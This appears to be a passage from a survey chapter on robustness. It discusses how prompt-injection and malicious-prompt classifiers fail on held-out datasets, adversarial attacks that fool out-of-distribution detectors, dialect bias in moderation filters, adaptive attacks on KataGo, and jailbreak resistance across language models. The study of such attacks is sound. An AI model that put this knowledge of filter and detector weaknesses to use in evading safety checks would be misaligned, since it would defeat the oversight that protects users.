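A filter can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack of a given kind at the threshold a developer needs. Suppose every attack of one kind scores higher than 95% of harmless messages and lower than the other 5%. The AUROC for that kind is 0.95, but a threshold that allows 1% false alarms catches none of these attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many attacks of each kind a filter catches at a stated, low false-alarm rate.

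### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested whether malicious-prompt classifiers recognise attacks or only the datasets the attacks came from. The study combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier was a simple model that read the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B language model at the end of each prompt.

The usual test trains on part of every dataset and tests on the rest. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains on all the datasets except one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. Under the usual test, the AUROC was 0.996. With whole datasets held out it fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs that the classifier ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers, which may not share a scale, but accuracy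 on individual datasets fell too:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, familiar dataset | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Half attacks, half harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks, 70% harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

All the Enron emails are harmless, so every flag is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The same classifier wrongly flagged only 0.4% of another harmless dataset that it had not seen, so the false-alarm rate on one dataset would be a poor guide to the rate on the next source of messages. AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points overall with three other language models. Results on the same dataset also varied between models. A classifier based on Llama caught 98.9% of one set of injections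 hidden in tool outputs, while one based on a small Qwen model caught none.

#### How a dataset becomes a shortcut

Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the correct label. A classifier could learn that text laid out like an Enron email is harmless without learning anything about attacks. The layout would then be a spurious feature, like the order number on the shop's old web form.

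The information needed for this shortcut was easy to find, since a separate classifier that Fomin trained to identify a prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Of the 50 features that mattered most to one version of the attack classifier, 28% lost at least half their weight or changed direction when some dataset was left out of training.

This doesn't prove that the shortcuts caused the drop. Removing the 14 features that Fomin identified as shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The drop also persisted in datasets that contained both attacks and harmless prompts, where recognising the dataset doesn't by itself reveal whether a prompt is an attack.

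#### Why the fixes failed

Fomin tried seven fixes, and none raised performance on held-out datasets by more than 0.7 points. In one, called "adversarial training", a second classifier is trained to predict the dataset from the attack classifier's internal features, and the attack classifier is trained to make that prediction harder while still recognising attacks. The method doesn't involve attacking the inputs. It raised overall performance by 0.4 points but lowered it on some datasets.

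Reweighting lowered performance by 0.5 to 1.0 points. It changes how much each dataset counts in training but not what the dataset contains, so recognising a dataset made up entirely of attacks is still an easy way to get the right answer.

Some of the information that identifies a dataset also identifies attacks. For example, the format of a tool's output might reveal which dataset it came from and also help a classifier find instructions hidden in it. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets, accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of injections and fell by 34.4 points on another. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

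None of the seven fixes added new examples from an attack generator, so the study doesn't show whether adding them would help. Rewriting attacks and harmless messages in the same range of styles would at least make style a poor predictor of the label.

Some newer detectors have better reported results on unfamiliar attacks. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector for combined text and images that stays accurate on several new attack collections. But most of these tests took the harmful examples from the new collection and the harmless ones from a separate benchmark, so here too the detector could have relied on differences between the datasets that have nothing to do with harm.

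Fomin also tested two ready-made prompt-injection classifiers on unfamiliar data, and they failed in opposite ways. One wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of the injections hidden in emails, documents and tool outputs. The other caught more than 99.9% of those injections but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

### Using an attack to make outliers

An OOD detector often works better if it has also seen examples of what to reject. In a method called outlier exposure, a classifier learns to give confident answers on familiar images and to spread its probability evenly over all categories on unfamiliar ones. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, write the training loss as

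$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(f_\theta(x'),U)\big].$$

$f_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns, CE is the classification loss, and KL measures how far those probabilities are from the even spread $U$. $D_{\text{in}}$ is the familiar data, $D_{\text{out}}$ is a set of example outliers, and $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. The detector then flags any image for which the classifier's probabilities are too even.

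Collecting outliers is expensive, and the most useful ones lie close to familiar data. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, use an attack to make them:

1. Convert each training image into a list of features that an image-generating diffusion model can use.
2. Change the features in small steps that raise the classifier's loss, and count the steps until its answer changes.
3. Keep the images that needed the fewest steps, since these lie nearest to a boundary between categories.
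4. Push their features across the boundary and a few steps further.
5. Have the diffusion model turn the results into pictures, and use these as outliers in training.

When the familiar data were CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the average false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate was 10.67%, compared with 40.31% for the best earlier method. The improvement was smaller with larger photographs from ImageNet, where the rate fell from 38.76% to 35.37%.

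Here the search is meant to leave the original category, but the resulting images could still be mislabelled. Pushing a picture of a cat across the boundary with "dog" might produce a picture of an ordinary dog, and the detector would then learn to reject dogs. The results suggest that this was not a serious problem on CIFAR-100.

### Small changes that defeat detectors

An attack can usually follow the gradient of a detector's score, just as it follows the gradient of a classifier's loss. By changing the score, it can make the system reject a familiar image or accept an unfamiliar one. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) showed that detectors of the time performed badly under such attacks. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from eight other datasets, and the attack could change each pixel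 value by up to 8/255 of its range. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the two kinds of image.

| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with a distance score | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, an earlier defence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD, their own defence | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

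An AUROC of zero means the detector ranked nearly every pair of images the wrong way round. Some earlier defences seemed stronger because researchers had attacked the classifier's answer instead of the detector's score. One had an AUROC of 0.813 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked its classifier, but 0.544 when they attacked its detector.

ATD uses a second network to generate outlier features, while a detector learns to tell them from real ones. ATD also trains on attacked versions of real images, both familiar and unfamiliar. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a simple simulation with points in a plane to show why both kinds matter. Training on attacked points of one kind, familiar or unfamiliar, protected the model only against attacks on that kind.

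Their method, HALO, therefore adds a penalty for each kind of image. For unfamiliar images, the loss becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(f_\theta(x'),U)+\beta\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x'),f_\theta(x'+\delta)\big).$$

The new term is large if a small change $\delta$ can alter the classifier's probabilities, and $\beta$ sets its weight. In the hardest test, the familiar images again came from CIFAR-10, but the unfamiliar ones came from CIFAR-100, whose images look very similar. HALO's AUROC was 0.834 without an attack and 0.489, no better than guessing, when both kinds of image were attacked. Standard outlier exposure scored 0.906 and 0.000 under the same two conditions. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, HALO scored 0.946 and 0.619.

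Robust detection has therefore improved since 2022, but it is still weak against a strong attack and performs worse than standard detection when nobody is attacking. In the CIFAR test, a developer who expects only natural shifts would do better with standard outlier exposure. Later methods face a similar trade-off. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) adds noise to images to weaken attacks, and more noise improves accuracy under attack but lowers it on clean images. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tries to avoid needing a large set of outliers. It also notes that earlier detectors treated familiar images as unfamiliar when they were attacked, which causes needless rejections.

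### Unequal false alarms

A low average false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for one group of users. Suppose 2% of the shop's million harmless messages are in Scots, and its filter wrongly flags 30% of these and 0.4% of the rest. The overall rate is just under 1%, but 6,000 of the 9,920 false alarms are for messages in Scots.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, found differences of this size in filters for image generators. They had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless prompts in five varieties of English, then ran the rewrites through an open-source filter called NSFW-T. For comparison, they added typing errors to the standard prompts until, by one measure of meaning, they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were.

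| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged | Change due to dialect | Change due to matching typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | – | – |
| Chicano | 43.8% | +28.2 points | −0.1 points |
| African American Vernacular | 32.4% | +16.8 points | 0.0 points |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | +5.7 points | +0.4 points |
| Indian | 15.7% | +0.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | −7.5 points | −0.1 points |

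The filter seems to have associated particular features of some dialects with harmful content. It wasn't simply reacting to unfamiliar text, since the typing errors made almost no difference. A shop that tested its filter only with misspelt messages would miss this problem.

OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more harmful prompts when they were written in other varieties of English. It caught 30.0% in standard English, 26.9% in African American Vernacular English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

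Training on equal amounts of standard English and each dialect removed the gap in an experiment with a filter of the same design as NSFW-T. When the filter trained only on standard English, its false-alarm rate on dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 points. Even 1% of dialect examples reduced the gap to about 0.1 points. With only 0.5%, the gap was 5.2 points. Drawing equally from each group during training reduced it to 3.0, and adding a DRO objective that focuses on the worst group reduced it only to 2.9. These results may be optimistic, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from two different datasets, and the retrained filter could have learned to tell the datasets apart. Also, no dialect speakers wrote or checked the prompts.

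Human labels can also introduce bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a finding by Sap and colleagues that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. Moving the threshold doesn't necessarily help. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity model wrongly flagged African American English more often than standard English at every threshold.

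#### Missed harm in other languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages, using harmless sentences that resemble hate speech and hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing. These are the results for Qwen3Guard-8B, a recent safety classifier:

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
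| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 |

Hindi speakers had the fewest false alarms because the classifier flagged so little Hindi, whether harmful or not. Reporting only false alarms would make them look the best treated, even though they got almost no protection. Larger models didn't solve this. Average AUROC over the other nine languages rose from 0.65 for a small version of the same classifier to 0.81 for this one, but in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. These error rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless sentences were deliberately difficult and the classifier is meant to judge requests to a chatbot.

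Measuring such gaps takes more data than developers might expect. Even if the true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, the best and worst results will differ by an average of 9.2 points by chance alone in a test with 100 examples per language. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher takes about 200 examples per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. The shop would need that many harmless messages in Scots to check for false alarms, and as many malicious ones to check for missed attacks.

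## Where does the analogy between attacks and distribution shift break down?

A filter can fail on an attack and on an honest message in Scots. In *Adversarial defense based on distribution transfer*, Chen, Yan and Dong (2023) treat these two kinds of failure as one problem. They call resistance to attacks a "corner case" of OOD generalisation and see "no essential difference" between adversarial and OOD inputs. They argue that ordinary changes to an image raise the loss somewhat and attacks raise it most, so attacks just pick out the most harmful OOD inputs. Their defence adds noise to an attacked image and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, which should bring the image back to the training distribution. On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept 78.1% accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255.

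This is too broad as a definition, because a search can also find familiar wordings such as "Kindly return what I paid for the kettle". Surveys of language models such as *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) usually list attacks and distribution shift separately, though *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such categories often overlap. A better argument for the analogy is based on where a model's errors lie, and part of that argument can be proved.

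### One set of errors

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) defines a classifier's error set $E$ as all the images it gets wrong. Adding random noise to an image and counting the mistakes measures how much of the surrounding space belongs to $E$, whereas attacking the image measures the distance to the nearest point of $E$.

Suppose the boundary of $E$ is flat near an image $x_0$. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, $\mu$ the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Then the distance to the nearest error is

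$$d(x_0,E)=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it, and this component is a single normal random variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so if $\sigma = 0.1$ and the error rate is 1%, the boundary is $2.33\times0.1\approx0.23$ away.

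A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noise vector has length $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx39$. The nearest error is only about 0.23 from the original image, about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. An attacker who spread a change of that length evenly over the image would move each value by about 0.0006, or 0.15 of a single step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

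Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe how networks tolerate strong random noise but fail on tiny changes chosen by an attacker. This happens because nearly all of the noise lies in directions that don't affect the output, while the attacker puts the whole change into the one direction that does. Linear classifiers behave the same way, so the contrast doesn't depend on anything peculiar to neural networks.

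Real boundaries are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the nearest error fairly well for most of the images they tested. For one ImageNet image, a classifier misread 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle when the noise was 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189.

A theorem that needs no assumption about the decision boundary shows that if the error rate in noise is $\mu$, and $\mu$ is below a half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, this distance is 0.23. To raise the median distance to 0.5, a developer would have to cut the error rate in noise to $\Phi(-5)$ or less, about three in ten million. Protecting noisy images from small attacks therefore requires almost eliminating ordinary errors on them.

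However, the theorem works in only one direction. Frequent errors in noise imply nearby errors, but a nearby error may lie in a region so thin that random noise almost never hits it. Training can also change one measure without the other. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise.

Random noise is also only one kind of shift. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped with noise and blur but hurt with fog and changes in contrast. On the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 55.3% after adversarial training and 85.7% after ordinary training. The calculation links attacks closely to noise, but we can learn little from it about other shifts, such as a shop's customers starting to phone instead of type.

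### Attackers respond to the defence

In a natural shift, the new input distribution usually stays fixed when the developer changes the model. Scottish customers will go on writing in Scots whatever the shop does to its assistant, so the distribution $Q$ of their messages stays the same while the shop adjusts the assistant's parameters $\theta$.

Against an attacker who studies the assistant, $Q$ becomes $Q_\theta$, because each change to the assistant changes which messages the attacker sends. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction. An attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines a fixed distribution, however malicious the attack is, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the procedure does depend on the model, those samples go out of date when the model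 changes. Chen and colleagues expect good results if a developer can sample enough training data from the nearby distributions, but an attacker can keep moving to parts of those distributions where the current model is weak.

Adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated defences that passed fixed tests. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 proposed defences that were weaker than first reported.

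*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that learned to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo but lost to human amateurs. In the best-known strategy, the cyclic attack, KataGo wrongly evaluates an endangered ring-shaped group of its stones as safe.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, KataGo's developer had added examples of the cyclic attack to the program's training, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained the attacker further against the new program, the attacker won 92% of games, and this training took only 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

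KataGo went through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. It usually learned to beat the attacker it had just trained against, but a newly trained attacker still won 81% of games against the final version at a moderate search setting. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final version. The attacker used another form of the cyclic attack, and people find all these forms about equally easy to defend against.

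The best objection is that users respond to a system too. If polite requests go unanswered, customers may learn to type "REFUND" in capitals. If customers learn that mentioning an electric shock brings a human within minutes, more of them will mention one. In both cases $Q$ depends on $\theta$, as it does with attackers. But the customers typing in capitals are moving towards messages that the assistant interprets correctly, while an attacker moves away from them. The customers who invent a shock are closer to attackers, since they gain when the assistant treats their claim as true.

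Some attackers also adapt slowly. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter designed to handle a common trick, misspelling words that usually identify spam. The filter still made errors in the worst case, but it was useful because spammers were using that trick at the time. When attackers adapt slowly, training on recent attacks may work about as well as training on recent data does under ordinary distribution shift.

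### A worst case has no frequency

KataGo plays better than any human in ordinary games but loses most games to an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. Nobody could have inferred either fact from the other. For the same reason, developers replay real conversations to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

Even if the boundary is flat and a developer knows the exact distance to the nearest error, predicting the error rate requires knowing how much inputs really vary, which an attack doesn't measure. In this ideal case, Ford and colleagues' formula gives an error rate in noise of $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest error and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. An error about 0.23 away implies a 1% failure rate when $\sigma$ is 0.1, but only about 1.6 failures in a million, roughly 6,000 times fewer, when $\sigma$ is 0.05.

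Researchers disagree about how much the frequency of errors matters for security. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need to alter anything. In their "test set attack", someone submits ordinary inputs until one fails, so a defence that causes more errors on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow argues in the same paper that the number of errors usually matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, common to many models and repeatable. A simple gradient attack, for example, produces only one altered version of each image, and that version fools most undefended models even though random noise would essentially never produce it.

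Both views can be right if the developer weighs attacked and ordinary inputs by how often each will occur. Suppose a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by $a$ and lowers it on attacked ones by $b$. If all errors cost the same, the defence is worthwhile only when the attacked share of inputs exceeds

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If hardening the shop's assistant raises missed refund requests from 2% to 4% and cuts successful attacks from 80% to 30%, it reduces total errors only when attacks make up more than $2/(2+50)$, or 3.8%, of inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real image classifiers in which one defence was better than no defence only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

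### The right answer may change

If an attack can make only tiny changes to an image, every image it can produce should have the same correct label as the original. Gilmer and colleagues describe this limit as a way to carry a known label over to new images, which lets researchers test a model on them automatically. Ford and colleagues also assume that noise doesn't change the correct label.

Natural shifts can change the right answer even when the input stays the same. If the shop extends its return period from 14 days to 30, the right answer to "I bought it three weeks ago, can I return it?" changes from no to yes. An attack generator that copies old labels can't prepare the assistant for this, and training on its output would reinforce the old answer.

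However, the guarantee comes from the size of the change, not the attacker's intentions. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to avoid detection, because viewers won't mind.

The handwritten-digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues was also tested on larger changes that altered only the background and left the digit readable. It classified none of these images correctly. The changes were so large that any limit on their size loose enough to allow them would also allow pictures of other digits, so the limit could no longer guarantee the label. In another test, drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled the classifier after a median of six tries.

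Many natural shifts preserve the correct label. For example, a cartoon of a lighthouse should still be labeled "lighthouse". Whether the correct label changes therefore distinguishes small-change attacks from some natural shifts, but it doesn't distinguish attacks from natural shifts in general.

### A rare attack can be repeated

Natural failures usually occur as often as the situations that cause them. If one message in ten million makes the assistant wrongly approve a refund, a shop that receives 50,000 messages a day will get one about every 200 days. But someone who discovers such a message can send it a hundred times the next day or post it on a forum, so its rarity no longer protects the shop.

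An attacker can sometimes find errors even when a model's error rate is low. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial dataset in which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million. In Go, human experts learned the cyclic attack and used it to consistently beat many superhuman programs.

Repetition also helps the defender, because a repeated attack is easy to notice. Since the attack stays the same, the shop can block the message or train on it, as KataGo's developer did with the original cyclic attack. The defence may fail against the next variation, but finding that variation takes some effort. The system can also limit how often people try. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban someone after a single attempt to upload a prohibited picture, which would leave an attacker little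 chance to experiment.

Honest users can repeat a rare message too. If a consumer group publishes a template letter for faulty kettles, a thousand customers may send it, and an assistant that misses one copy will probably miss them all. This would look much like a repeated attack in the shop's records. But the group didn't choose the wording to get past the assistant, so most template letters will cause no trouble.

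### Image classifiers under both attacks and shifts

We can't infer from these differences how closely the two kinds of robustness correlate in practice. The largest study of images, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested 706 classifiers, most of them adversarially trained, on 23 shifts in the data and six kinds of attack not used in training. The shifts included new photographs, renditions such as drawings, and artificial damage such as fog. On the shifted images, the study measured accuracy both with and without an attack.

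Models were less robust to attacks when the images shifted. Accuracy under attack dropped by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against changes to each pixel, and by 27 points for the corresponding ImageNet models. A model's accuracy under attack on familiar images still predicted its accuracy under attack on shifted images well. For most shifts, a linear fit between the two explained more than 90% of the variation between models.

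That result compares attacks with attacks. For the analogy, the more important comparison is between accuracy under attack on familiar images and ordinary accuracy on shifted ones. Li and colleagues found no evident relationship on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet. These CIFAR-10 models show how far apart the two can be:

| Model | Familiar images | Shifted images | Familiar, attacked | Shifted, attacked |
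|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Most robust model on familiar images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| CARD-Deck, designed for damaged images | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

CARD-Deck copes best with shifted images but has almost no resistance to attacks. Yet one kind of robustness need not come at the expense of the other, since the model in the second row beats basic adversarial training in every column. The lack of a general relationship fits Wang and colleagues' finding that training on attacks can either raise or lower reliance on spurious features.

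Even among attacks, robustness to one kind does not always carry over to another. A model's robustness to attacks under one limit on pixel changes predicted its robustness under other such limits fairly well. On CIFAR-10, though, robustness to attacks that change each pixel's value barely predicted robustness to an attack that slightly shifts pixels' positions.

Li and colleagues extended their linear trends to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on familiar images. Under attack, this model would correctly classify only 66% of shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% of shifted ImageNet images. No real model is close to perfect, so these figures depend on the trends continuing far beyond the data. Robustness transferred especially poorly to fog on ImageNet, where a gain of 10 points on familiar images came with a gain of about 1 point in fog.

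Treating attacks and distribution shift as one problem did not help either. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed using a method from OOD generalisation to train on several attacks as if each were a separate source of data. When Li and colleagues tested a model trained this way on images that were both shifted and attacked, its accuracy was 26.2%, compared with 30.2% for basic adversarial training.

### Correlations in language models

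There is less evidence on language models. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested two methods of cleaning up prompts on three models. One asks the model to find and remove suspicious text, which should help with attacks. The other asks it to rewrite the input in the style of given examples, which should help with unfamiliar text. They tested both methods on four datasets: two of attacked text, one of product reviews and one of medical cases.

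One study found limited transfer between robustness to attacks and robustness to distribution shift. The relationship was neutral for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, negative for the 13-billion-parameter version, and positive for Mixtral, a larger model. But each benchmark contributed only three or four scores per model, and the researchers rescaled these to a range of 0 to 1, so a small difference on one benchmark could count as much as a large one on another.

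The negative result comes mostly from a cleaning method that failed. On the 13-billion-parameter model, removing suspicious text lowered accuracy on one set of attacked prompts from 77.4% to 58.3%, even though the method was meant for attacks. The same method raised accuracy on product reviews from 75.7% to 80.5%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this one benchmark strongly affected their conclusion.

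A much larger study, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), tested 121 language models and found a strong positive correlation between scores on attacked text and scores on unfamiliar text (0.75, with a 95% range of 0.65 to 0.83). The attacked text came from *Adversarial GLUE* and a successor. The unfamiliar text consisted of sentences from a sentiment task, rewritten in styles such as Shakespearean or biblical English or altered with typing errors.

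General ability probably explains much of this correlation. The models ranged from 0.8 billion parameters to leading commercial systems, and a more capable model will do better on both tests. The same study found a correlation of 0.73 between avoiding false statements and writing secure code, which have little in common except that more capable models do both better. The researchers didn't compare each model's score with the score predicted from its accuracy on ordinary text, a comparison that Taori and colleagues made for images.

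The test of attacked text also leaves out the attacker's ability to respond, because researchers wrote the attacked sentences in advance and gave every model the same ones. Under Gilmer and colleagues' distinction, such sentences form a fixed distribution, so it is unsurprising that models handle them much as they handle other unfamiliar text. A fixed test also can't include inputs tailored to a model that researchers never attacked when building the test.

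Jailbreaks produced a very different pattern. These scores, out of 100, come from four of the 20 highest-ranked models, all of them older than the best models of late 2026:

| Model | Attacked text | Unfamiliar text | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 61.6 | 88.1 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.8 | 86.5 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 | 86.9 | 51.4 |
| Grok 3 | 66.3 | 89.6 | 47.4 |

The four models handle unfamiliar text about equally well, but two resist nearly all the jailbreaks and the other two resist only about half. Resistance also depends on the kind of jailbreak. Within a test, the gap between a model's best and worst categories averaged 47.0 points for jailbreaks, compared with 13.6 for unfamiliar text. A developer who has tested a model on Shakespearean English can be fairly confident that it will handle biblical English, but a model that resists a request framed as role-play may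 still answer the same request when it is written in code.
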